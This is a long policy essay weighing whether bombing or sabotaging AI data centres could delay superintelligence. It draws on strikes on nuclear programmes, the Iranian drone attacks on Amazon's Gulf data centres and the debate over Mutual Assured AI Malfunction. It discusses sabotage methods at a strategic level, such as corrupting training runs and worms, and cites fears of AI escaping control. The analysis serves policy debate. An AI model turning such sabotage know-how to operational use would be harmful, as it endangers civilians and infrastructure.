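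An attack would be harder for China than for the United States. The United States has far more compute spread over far more sites, and China has less ability to attack at that distance. China also relies on imported chips, so an attack on the American supply would hurt its own projects. The researcher considers a Chinese attack of this kind almost infeasible. A coalition that wants to enforce a halt on everyone would therefore have the most difficulty using force to stop the country with the most compute.

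A much rougher estimate gives a similar answer. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of about one to two years. Destroying 90% of a country's compute might therefore set it back by about one to two years, or less if it rebuilt.

### How the assumptions affect the result

In the model, the victim keeps racing and spends whatever it takes to stick to its original building plans. A real government might instead slow down, negotiate, or conclude that another attack would follow, and the delay would then be longer than in the model. But those plans were made before any attack, and a frightened government might spend far more on AI than it had planned, which would make the delay shorter.

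The model also leaves out the effect on investors. The researcher acknowledges that few companies or insurers would want to pay for data centres after an attacker had shown it was willing to destroy them. If private funding stopped, recovery would take longer unless the state replaced it. The state probably would if it shared the attacker's view of AI's importance and thought superintelligence would decide who rules the world.

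The model covers only attacks on compute, so it may understate how much delay a wider campaign could cause. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, also considers sabotage of training by hackers and insiders, and calls physical attacks on data centres "likely unnecessary". However, the model calculates delays from a given share of compute destroyed, and air defences, hidden clusters and missed targets would all reduce the share that a real attack destroyed.

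The assumption about software is the hardest to judge. The AI Futures Project expects AI to take over increasing amounts of AI research, so that each advance speeds up the next. Algorithms would then improve so quickly near the end that a victim could soon make up for lost chips. If advances don't speed each other up, chips would stay scarce for longer and an attack would cause a longer delay. The delay would be shorter if researchers need fewer chips for their experiments than the group assumes. No AI industry has yet lost most of its chips, so there are no past cases to settle the disagreement with.

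Perhaps the most important assumption is that the victim can still get new chips after the first attack, unless the attacker also stops production. This fits a contest between the United States and China better than it fits Yudkowsky's halt. Under his scheme, a coalition including the main chip-making countries would already track every chip sold. A small country that had gathered enough chips for one illegal cluster might then be unable to replace them, so bombing the cluster could delay it for many years. But the same chip controls that made the bombing so effective would also have made the cluster hard to build in the first place.

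### What happened to Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Iran has already attacked commercial data centres, though not to slow down AI. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March, and a drone that came down nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* cites a description of this as perhaps the first documented deliberate attack by a state on such sites. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they wanted to identify the centres' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work, according to Millennium Post's *Future of Warfare*.

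Amazon reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting. The next morning, people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi could not pay for taxis, order food or check their bank balances on their phones. The effects elsewhere were small. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) explains that Amazon designs its network so that other data centres can take over when one fails, although losing several in the same area may leave too little capacity.

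Repairs took much longer than Amazon had hoped. In the spring it expected its UAE operations to be back to normal in several months, according to the Croatian report *Popravak podatkovnih centara u UAE-u i Bahreinu trajat će mjesecima* (Bug). In April it lost a second group of data centres in Bahrain, which took its whole operation there offline. In September, more than six months after the first attack, Amazon said it could not restore access in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones (Reuters, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*). Customers permanently lost any data they had kept only there, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). Amazon promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

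The damage to Amazon's centres is weak evidence that bombing a data centre would stop AI training there for at least half a year. These centres mainly served banks, hospitals and other ordinary customers, and were far smaller than those companies build for AI. Most of the Bahrain customers had already moved their work to other regions before the operation failed, so Amazon had little reason to rebuild at any price within range of more drones, whereas a government that believed it was losing a race would have a strong reason to do so. Training can also move, because engineers regularly save copies of a half-trained system and can continue from the latest one wherever they find enough chips.

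The attacks are better evidence of how investors react. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reports that OpenAI had still not signed a lease at a planned 5-gigawatt complex in the UAE, where each gigawatt might cost at least $50 billion. But investment continued worldwide. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) notes that Amazon had committed $220 billion to infrastructure for 2026. Money may move to safer places, which is easier for a company with sites on several continents than for a country whose whole territory is under threat.

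The UAE is also considering spreading its AI project over more sites and putting parts of it underground, according to Reuters, which would be expensive but would make a later attack harder. If an attacker has to return every few years, as in the model, they would probably find fewer easy targets each time.

### Attacking early enough

Attacks on chip production cause the longest delay, and need to hit fewer sites, if they come early, before the victim has installed the chips it will need. But the evidence that could justify bombing another country's industry, such as an AI system clearly close to outdoing all human researchers, would probably appear late. By then the victim might already have most of the chips it needs, and the attacker could hope for at most three years of delay.

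Waiting is also dangerous because nobody will know which year is the last one, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. But acting on weaker evidence may start a war over a danger that was decades away or never existed. In terms of the previous section's test, the estimate of *q* is least certain when a strike would achieve the most.

Yudkowsky's scheme avoids part of this problem, because building a large cluster would itself trigger a strike. But the coalition's members would need to be convinced much earlier, when they signed up to the rule. They would then have to stay convinced through years in which nothing terrible happened, perhaps because the rule was working.

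### What people could do with the time

The most obvious use for extra years is AI safety research. If each year of delay lowers the risk from AI by one percentage point, in line with McAleese's estimate, three years would lower it by about 3 points and five years by about 5. The strike in the worked example had an expected loss of 12 points for someone who counts deaths, so a three-year delay would offset it only if each year lowered the risk by 4 points. Someone who cares mainly about future generations, and puts the loss at 1 point, could justify the strike with a single year of delay.

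These figures assume that the strike delays superintelligence everywhere. A strike on a Chinese project delays that project, but if American companies carry on, superintelligence may arrive no later than it would have without the strike. The attacker gains a lead over its rival. It could use that lead to work on safety, but it could just as easily go faster. Only a coalition that has stopped its own training can expect a strike to postpone superintelligence for everyone.

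A delay won by bombing may also be worse for safety than the same delay won by agreement. The researcher who built the model expects the attacked country to move its leading project into protected sites under military or intelligence control, and to prioritise capabilities that could defeat the attacker. Outside scientists would find it harder to tell whether the project was being run carefully. Governments that had been discussing inspections would have to deal with the war first. A strike might still frighten the attacked country into negotiating, but a country forced to accept inspections would have strong reasons to cheat.

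Some critics think that even an agreed halt could make AI more dangerous. Their main concern is "overhang", the gap that builds up when chips and algorithms improve while nobody may use them to train more capable systems. *Pause For Thought*, an overview of a 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that AI advances through both better algorithms and better hardware. A ban on training might slow work on algorithms while chips kept getting faster and cheaper. When the ban ended, companies could use all of the improvement at once. Matthew Barnett warned in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that capabilities might then jump "almost overnight", and that a longer halt would mean a bigger jump.

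Suppose a three-year halt begins one year before superintelligence would have arrived. If progress resumes where it left off, superintelligence comes three years late. If companies instead catch up immediately to where they would have been without the halt, it comes only two years late, and nobody has had a chance to study the intermediate systems. If safety research depends on studying those systems, losing that chance could matter more than losing the third year of delay.

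The AI researcher Nora Belrose made an early version of this broader case against a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She doubted that governments could ever set up a worldwide pause that achieved its supporters' aims, and thought that enforcing one would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. According to a wiki entry about her, *Nora Belrose*, she expected illegal laboratories to spring up in countries that had paused and to train their systems remotely on hardware in countries that had not. She also argued, according to the same entry, that a pause could disrupt safety research that was going well and lead to a jump too fast to study.

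Supporters of a halt have replies to each of these points. The hardware gap depends on chips piling up during the halt. A treaty could also limit chip production, and even without a limit, companies would probably order fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train better systems. Governments could also end the halt in stages, gradually raising the permitted amount of compute. This would reduce the jump, but only if everyone kept to the stages when extremely profitable systems were within reach.

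The illegal laboratories are a problem mainly if some countries can ignore the halt, which is why Yudkowsky wanted to be able to bomb data centres outside the agreement. His side can therefore use Belrose's objection to argue for force, although her fear of tyranny counts against the enforcement that would be needed. When a critic in the comments on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* suggested that she was attacking a straw man, she replied that she disagreed about what the proposed policies would do. Her reply is fair, because judging a policy should include considering what happens if it only half works.

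Overhang is a weaker objection to a strike than to a halt, because a strike destroys chips that a halt would leave idle. The victim comes back with less hardware than it would have had, so it can't suddenly use a large unused stock. But its algorithms could still improve in the meantime, since researchers who spend three years short of chips have good reason to find ways of doing more with fewer. They can then apply those methods at full scale once the new data centres open.

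## What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

The delay model assumes that the victim of an attack rebuilds and keeps racing. Nobody has tested this assumption on an AI industry, but governments have attacked nuclear programmes several times, and historians can trace what the victims did next. A country that wants a nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which it makes in a reactor, or highly enriched uranium, which it makes by concentrating the rare form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Both routes need large, unusual plants, which an attacker can target much as it could target AI data centres.

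### Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, before it started up. Thirty years later, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer drew on new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and found that the raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, but also forced it onto a harder and slower technical route. Her summary for policymakers, the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, explains that Iraq wanted to use Osirak to learn skills it would need if it later obtained a more suitable, uninspected reactor. It did not intend to make plutonium for a bomb at Osirak itself, which was under international inspection.

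After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein committed ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money to the site, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, and by 1987 Iraq had started work on the weapon itself. Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb when the Gulf War interrupted the programme in 1991. UN inspectors who arrived after the war were surprised by how far the programme had got, according to The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*.

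The same article quotes the opposing view of Amos Yadlin, who flew in the raid and later headed Israeli military intelligence. He argued that Iraq's programme, and later Syria's, never fully resumed after Israel bombed them. For Iraq, this is hard to reconcile with the archives, which show a much larger effort after the raid than before it. Iraq's programme was stopped by its defeat in 1991, after it invaded Kuwait, and by the inspections that followed. A country that attacks a nuclear programme cannot count on a similar war to end it.

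A better defence of the raid is that Saddam might have decided to build a bomb even without it. He would then have had a working reactor and staff who knew how to handle plutonium, so destroying the reactor would have set him back by years. But France supplied the fuel and would probably have stopped if inspectors had caught Iraq making plutonium. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence suggests that the raid somewhat delayed a route to the bomb that Iraq was not yet seriously following, and gave Iraq a strong reason to follow another.

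On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in Syria's eastern desert, that Israel and the United States believed was a reactor built with North Korean help. Syria denied that it was a reactor, cleared the site, and did not retaliate. Israel did not officially acknowledge the strike for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to hold back. As far as anyone has shown, Syria never built a replacement, but civil war broke out in 2011, so nobody can tell whether Assad would have tried again given another decade of peace.

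Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how far the programme has advanced. A country that has barely begun may find rebuilding too expensive and struggle to find another supplier. A country that can already carry out every step from ore to bomb material can rebuild faster, has officials and scientists whose careers depend on the programme, and may conclude that only a bomb will prevent the next attack. For countries between these stages, the effects are mixed. Syria fits the first description, but Iraq fits it less well, because it had little nuclear capability of its own in 1981 and still went on to build a bigger programme.

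### Iran

The attacks on Iran's nuclear programme began with sabotage. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, got into the control systems at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, in 2009 or earlier. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, until they broke, while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it might have broken about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 machines. Iran replaced them, and its output of enriched uranium continued to rise in 2010. American officials reportedly believed that the sabotage had delayed Iran by up to two years, while outside experts thought the delay was much shorter. Even if it was only a few months, the attackers achieved it without killing anyone or starting a war.

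By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% needed for a bomb. By the standard of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, this was enough for ten bombs if enriched further, according to Radio Farda's Persian-language report *آژانس*. Iran has long denied wanting a bomb. On 12 June it told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but Israel started bombing before they could. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* that no inspector has ever seen the plant and that the agency doesn't know exactly where it is.

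The United States bombed Natanz, Isfahan and the underground plant at Fordow on 22 June, and Israel's attacks lasted until 24 June. President Trump said the US bombing had "obliterated" the programme. Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA on 2 July. Iran and the agency agreed on procedures for inspections in September, but Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed another resolution on Iran's programme. These dates come from an IAEA report whose text appears in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

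On 28 February 2026, eight months after Trump declared Iran's nuclear programme destroyed, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. Trump insisted the aim was to prevent an Iranian bomb. The heaviest fighting died down in April, but talks on limiting the programme never got going. The war damaged more nuclear sites, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September but could not enter any other facility. That month, the UN nuclear agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council.

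As of the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, inspectors could no longer verify the location or condition of Iran's 440.9 kg of 60% enriched uranium. They also could not find another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026), and therefore could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of this uranium. Satellites have photographed vehicles moving near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran keeps 60% enriched uranium. The United States is offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran argues that it has no duty to accept full monitoring as long as the United States threatens to attack it.

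None of this shows that Iran is building a bomb. The attacks hit its main enrichment plants and may have set it back by years. But before June 2025 inspectors visited Iranian sites almost every day, and afterwards the attackers had to guess what was happening there. This is perhaps the most worrying part of the record for anyone who hopes that bombing a data centre would help enforce a halt, because a halt depends on inspections, which bombing may end.

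### When states attack, and how to count success

A few famous raids could be misleading, so the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps looked for patterns across many cases. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 when states targeted nuclear sites in countries without nuclear weapons. In 2011, Braut-Hegghammer counted only three attacks aimed specifically at a nuclear programme: Osirak, Syria, and the Allied operations of 1942–43 against a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany. She listed the raids on nuclear sites during the Iran–Iraq War and the Gulf War separately.

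Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* also covers cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered an attack but did not carry it out. A list of actual attacks can't show what holds governments back. The study found no sign that fear of retaliation or foreign condemnation deterred them. Governments attacked, or came close to it, when they felt gravely threatened by the prospect of the other country getting the bomb. In the 2010 version, the three things that make the threat seem worse are an earlier violent conflict between the two countries, a highly autocratic government in the country seeking the bomb, and opposed foreign policies.

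This makes a threat to bomb data centres more believable than many people assume. A government that truly feared a rival's superintelligence might well attack despite the danger. In the worked example, that willingness raises both the chance that a threat deters and the chance that it leads to war. But the study covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so it can't show that governments would be as willing to attack Russia, China or the United States.

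It is harder to judge whether the attacks worked. Kreps and Fuhrmann, in *Attacking the Atom*, ask whether bombing affects the spread of nuclear weapons, and the answer depends on what the targeted states would have done otherwise. The attack on Osirak counts as a success if Saddam would have built a bomb without it, and probably as a failure if he would not have. Attacks during a larger war are also difficult to judge because defeat can itself end a nuclear programme. Germany never got a bomb, but the Allies also conquered Germany. After the Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq found many nuclear sites that the bombers had not known about, and they were able to dismantle the programme from the ground because Iraq had lost.

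### China, 1963–64

The United States considered and rejected an attack on China's nuclear programme, the case most like a strike on a great power. In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would upset world politics so badly that it would be "intolerable". Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified documents to trace the search for ways to stop it. In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, listed options including sabotage, a blockade, conventional air raids and a tactical nuclear weapon. In a covering note they called open force unrealistic, because even if it made China sign a treaty banning nuclear tests, China might not keep to it. They also warned that if the United States acted alone, China might retaliate and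 the fighting might spread. They thought Soviet cooperation could make the difference between escalation and a quick Chinese surrender on the issue.

Kennedy therefore had his envoy in Moscow ask Nikita Khrushchev that July whether he would act against China's programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. He thought China would become "more restrained" once it had the bomb. In September, Taiwan proposed sending commandos. Kennedy wondered whether 300 to 500 men could fly that far into China without being shot down, and he did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 landing in Cuba. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for a conventional air attack, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

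The most careful analysis came from Robert Johnson, a State Department planner. In *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action* (1964), he estimated that an attack would at best put China's plants out of operation for four or five years. The United States might not have found them all. Once China had rebuilt, Washington would have to decide whether to attack again in worse conditions. A more lasting effect would require destroying China's research centres, which look like ordinary buildings from the air, and probably killing its scientists and engineers too. He concluded that a Chinese bomb would not be dangerous enough to justify this, since the United States would remain far stronger.

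Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, thought this too optimistic. He pointed out that Soviet power had grown enormously in the fifteen years since the first Soviet test. He expected an air attack to gain two to five years and to discourage China from rebuilding. If the attack was secret, China might prefer to say nothing about it. Robert Johnson answered that one attack would only buy time and that repeating it would be very difficult. Others worried that the precedent might encourage Egypt to attack Israel's nuclear sites. Robert Komer, of the White House staff, recorded the argument in a memo of 18 September 1964.

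Over lunch three days earlier, Bundy, the secretaries of state and defence, and John McCone, the CIA's director, had already agreed to let the test happen rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". McCone (1964), in *Memorandum for the Record*, noted that the secretary of state did not need to know the date of the test, since he thought it inevitable and knew of nothing he would do about it. President Johnson approved the decision the same day. He was running for re-election as the candidate of peace and did not want the war in Vietnam to become a war with China. Bundy raised the matter with the Soviet Union once more, and its ambassador told him that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against either the Soviet Union or the United States.

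China tested an atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. The CIA had expected a plutonium bomb, supplied by a reactor at Baotou, but American scientists who analysed the debris found uranium, and Baotou had no such reactor. The enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which Robert Johnson had considered unfinished and perhaps impossible to finish, had been making bomb-grade uranium since January. Chinese workers had assembled a device by 19 August, so an attack on the plants at Baotou and Lanzhou in September would have come too late to prevent the test, though it would have limited how many bombs China could build afterwards.

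China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it did not use them as cover to attack its neighbours, as Kennedy had feared. Within eight years an American president visited Beijing. Burr and Richelson think an attack would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good. They are probably right, although Rowen's long-term concern was reasonable, since China tested an intercontinental missile in 1980 and later helped Pakistan get the bomb.

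The peaceful outcome is only partly reassuring about AI. Robert Johnson could predict that China would be cautious because its leaders would control the bomb and wanted to survive. A government that fears a rival will use superintelligence to dominate others can hope for similar caution. But if it fears, as Yudkowsky does, that nobody will control the superintelligence, the rival's caution would not help once the system exists.

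### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Even without its enrichment plants, Iran could keep the 440.9 kg of enriched uranium it had already made, and it could move the stock by road. Training an AI model requires chips to keep running throughout, so a strike before training ends is more promising than a strike on a nuclear plant. A strike after training is less promising, because the finished model is a file that its owner can copy to another continent in hours and run on other chips.

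Strikes on AI are less promising because know-how would survive them. Iraq lost its reactor in 1981 but kept its scientists, who began working on a different route to a bomb. AI researchers would keep even more after losing a data centre, because much of what they know is already in published papers and code. If Robert Johnson's reasoning holds for AI, a lasting effect would require attacking the researchers, which Yudkowsky's proposal does not include.

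Attackers have faced the problem of civilian use before, since Osirak was a research reactor and Iran described its plants as civilian. The problem would be worse with AI, because a large data centre may also serve hospitals and banks, whereas few people in Baghdad relied on Osirak. Bombing a data centre would do more harm to civilians and be harder to justify abroad. Robert Johnson thought foreign opinion might accept an attack on China if China was openly breaking a worldwide arms agreement. By that reasoning, a strike to enforce an agreed halt to AI development would be easier to justify than one to help a country win an AI race. But Johnson also expected China to have its bomb before any such agreement existed.

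The size of a great power's AI industry makes it harder to set back with strikes. Israel destroyed one reactor in Iraq and one suspected reactor in Syria, and the American raid of June 2025 hit three sites. In the delay model, even a moderate setback for a leading AI power requires hitting several dozen sites. A small country that imports all its chips is more like Syria. The United States makes or designs much of what its AI industry needs, and China is trying to do the same, so both are more like the countries that Braut-Hegghammer expects to rebuild quickly and with more determination.

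The greatest difference between attacking those nuclear programmes and attacking AI data centres is the victim's power to retaliate, which makes strikes much less promising now. In 1964 China had no bomb, but the United States still worried that it would respond to a strike by attacking Taiwan or American bases in Asia. Iran had no bomb in 2026 either, and its drones put Amazon's data centres in the Gulf out of action. China can now destroy American cities. The nearest thing to a precedent for attacking a nuclear power's programme is Iraq's attempt in 1991 to hit Israel's nuclear centre at Dimona, when Israel was widely believed to have the bomb. Rodman writes that at least one Iraqi missile was aimed there and came nowhere near it. Israel did not retaliate, but because the attack missed, this is poor evidence of what a nuclear power would do if it lost the centre of a programme it thought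 its future depended on.

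## Threatening sabotage to deter a rival's AI project

If a government gives up an AI project because it expects an attack, no attack is needed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hoped this kind of deterrence would keep the peace between AI powers. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return.

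They start from the position of countries without a superintelligence when a rival has one. The rival might invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even find a way to disable other countries' nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, everyone else would be in danger too, including its allies. The authors think other governments would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it got that far, and could do so fairly easily.

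"Superintelligence Strategy" arranges the possible attacks on an escalation ladder, an ordered list of hostile steps that helps rivals judge how serious a move is. The lowest rung is spying, followed by covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers make training go wrong without revealing who did it. The next rungs are cyberattacks that the victim can plainly see, then physical attacks on data centres. The top rung is wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI. A government would escalate only as far as it had to, and its rival could back down at any rung.

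Much of the paper's advice is about keeping this ladder from leading to war. Governments should warn each other which projects they would sabotage and how. They should build large AI data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and accept inspections, so that nobody destroys a data centre that only runs a chatbot. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that a country should avoid protecting its AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. The scheme depends on countries leaving their most valuable projects exposed, because sabotage can't deter a country whose projects are safe from it.

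### Whether MAIM describes the world or recommends a policy

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell whether the paper was predicting this state of affairs or recommending it. The paper does both. The prediction is the bolder part, since the paper says that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers. It also advises governments to preserve this mutual vulnerability and make it safer. Someone could accept the prediction and reject the advice, for example if they think the superpowers are sliding into a dangerous standoff and should try to get out of it.

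There is little public evidence that the prediction has come true. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis asks why, apart from export controls, nobody sees threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress today. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research organisation RAND, finds that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to think in these terms. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. According to most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Successful covert sabotage might never become public, so the lack of public evidence isn't conclusive, but a threat can't deter a government that hasn't noticed it.

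The proposal's defenders have also put the claim more cautiously. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they expect MAIM to become the default as nations recognise the possibility. Hendrycks and Khoja describe an impulse towards sabotage that governments could turn into a system of deterrence with the right measures. This version is more plausible than the original claim but less reassuring, because governments still have to create most of the stability.

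MAIM and Yudkowsky's proposal both end in attacks on data centres if all else fails, but they differ in almost everything that comes before, even though people sometimes treat them as one idea.

| | Yudkowsky's halt | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Nobody trains more capable AI | Nobody gets far enough ahead to dominate |
| Who acts | A coalition that obeys the same rule | Each rival, for its own security |
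| What triggers an attack | Building a large cluster outside the agreement | A bid for dominance, such as leaving AI research to AIs |
| Order of steps | Agreement first, force as a last resort | Threats first, inspections and agreements later |

The order of steps reflects a disagreement about what would get governments to negotiate. Yudkowsky wants them to recognise the danger of extinction first, then agree on a rule. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without some way to detect and stop cheating. In their view, fear of sabotage would give governments a reason to open their data centres to inspection, and the inspections could later support a treaty. MAIM therefore requires less of governments at the start, since they need only fear each other. But a government that fears only its rival has no reason to stop its own project, and MAIM allows AI to keep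 improving as long as nobody gets too far ahead. To someone who expects any superintelligence to kill everyone, MAIM helps only if governments use the extra time to agree on something stricter.

### What a deterrent needs

A threat deters a rival only if the rival knows which act would bring a response and believes the threatening government would follow through. That government must be able to detect the act and have the means to respond. The rival also needs some assurance that it will be safe if it holds back, because a country that expects an attack either way might as well go ahead.

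Suppose a government would gain *G* by crossing the line, and an attack would cost it *L*. The chance of an attack is *a* if it crosses the line and *b* if it holds back. On average, crossing is worth *G* − *aL* and holding back is worth −*bL*. So it holds back only if

(*a* − *b*) × *L* > *G*

Suppose *G* is 5 and *L* is 10, in invented units. If rivals would attack 90% of the time when it crosses the line and 10% of the time when it doesn't, the left side is 8 and the threat works. If poor intelligence makes those figures 50% and 30%, the left side is 2 and the threat fails. Greater aggression that adds ten percentage points to both figures doesn't improve deterrence, because only the difference between them affects it. Good detection therefore matters as much to deterrence as good weapons.

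Abecassis tests MAIM against a similar but longer list of seven conditions. He splits the requirement for a clear line into several parts, and asks whether the threatened harm outweighs the possible gain and whether the prospect of harm influences leaders at all. He doesn't list assurance as a separate condition, though he suggests at the end that threats might work better alongside credible promises to share the benefits of AI.

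### A line that both sides can see

Hendrycks's main example of a line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs develop the next generation of AI without people doing the research. Abecassis objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react, because a country whose AIs can already do this may need very little more time to turn them into a decisive weapon. A country can also approach the line in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. A company that trains a better programming model is probably also training a better AI researcher, even if it doesn't mean to. It often can't predict how good the model will be, and further work after training can improve the model again. A foreign government would have to judge all this from outside the company.

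Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to interfere. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and rivals seem reluctant to find out. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate for the think tank IAPS, gives a similar example. Russia doesn't know exactly which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is probably more cautious than it would be if NATO never fired.

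They are right that a vague line can deter, but their examples work partly because the forbidden acts are events, such as a blackout or a jet crossing a border. Handing AI research over to AIs happens gradually. If AIs do 60% of a company's research one year and 80% the next, a rival may be unable to say in which month the line was crossed. A slow recursion also leaves less time than it seems, because the rival has to notice it, decide what to do and climb the ladder, pausing to let the other side back down. At two months for each of the four rungs above spying, the climb would take eight months, which may be longer than a recursion measured in months.

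Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering many of them in one place, both of which outsiders can see. This moves MAIM close to Yudkowsky's rule, under which building a large cluster is itself the offence. But Abecassis's line would forbid far more, including much AI work that threatens nobody, and Abecassis accepts that some benefits of AI would come later. A government would lose little by obeying a narrow ban on recursion, but its rivals would struggle to detect a breach. They could more easily detect a breach of a broad ban on large clusters, but the government would lose more by obeying it.

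### Detecting a breach

Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count aircraft or missiles, and that even the best tests are imprecise. Two governments can study the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead, so each may enter a crisis expecting to win.

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres, the easiest things to watch, may reveal too little about a rival's progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed far less computing infrastructure than its American competitors, partly thanks to better algorithms, which spy satellites can't photograph. Senior American officials said it surprised them. Arnold also notes that spying could raise tensions, since a government that catches a foreign agent in its leading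 laboratory can't easily tell whether the agent came to check on its progress or to steal the model.

Inspections would help, and the original paper proposes using the threat of sabotage to obtain them. Abecassis considers this circular, because a government can't threaten to attack whoever crosses the line unless it can see who has crossed it, and it needs the inspections to see that. It might instead threaten data centres that show no sign of dangerous work, or targets unrelated to AI, until the rival lets inspectors in. He thinks states would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

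Hendrycks and Khoja say that states won't rush to accept inspections without a strong cause, and that deterrence could provide one. This doesn't really solve the problem, because deterrence itself relies on the information that inspections would provide. The two might develop gradually. Large data centres are visible from space, so a government could begin by demanding information about those alone, and rely on spies for the rest. But at that early stage it would know least about what it was threatening.

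### The means to stop a project

The case for MAIM is stronger on whether states are able to sabotage a rival's project. Hendrycks and Khoja note that leading AI data centres are too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take money and time, so a project that did it would fall behind in the race.

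Abecassis grants much of this but thinks that sabotage would only slow a project down. Developers who discover a corrupted training run can go back to an earlier copy. AI chips come in several types and belong to many owners, so somebody would probably notice a worm like Stuxnet and turn off the power before it spread far. Abecassis has also taken part in tabletop exercises in which players act out an AI race. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both carried on more slowly. He admits the sample is small, but he had not yet seen cyberwarfare or even airstrikes halt AI development in these exercises.

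Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which convinces someone that an act will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens to make them regret it even if it succeeds. Denial is usually less likely to lead to escalation, because the defender only has to block the act. MAIM mostly relies on denial. Abecassis doubts that a delay would deter a government that hoped to dominate the world or feared that another would. Its rivals would have to threaten punishment severe enough to outweigh a prize that large, such as attacks on other industries or open war.

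Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The threat could push the rival towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection instead of research. If the rival refused every request to negotiate and kept fortifying its data centres, it would reveal its intentions.

A better reply is that MAIM is meant to prevent a monopoly, and a delay can do that if it is longer than the leader's lead. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in AI, so a six-month setback would erase the American lead if China kept working. The physical attacks in the delay model caused delays of one to five years. That may well be enough for MAIM's purpose, but not for Yudkowsky, who wants nobody to build a superintelligence. After such an attack, the Americans would have strong reason to sabotage China in return, which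 is roughly what happened in the exercises.

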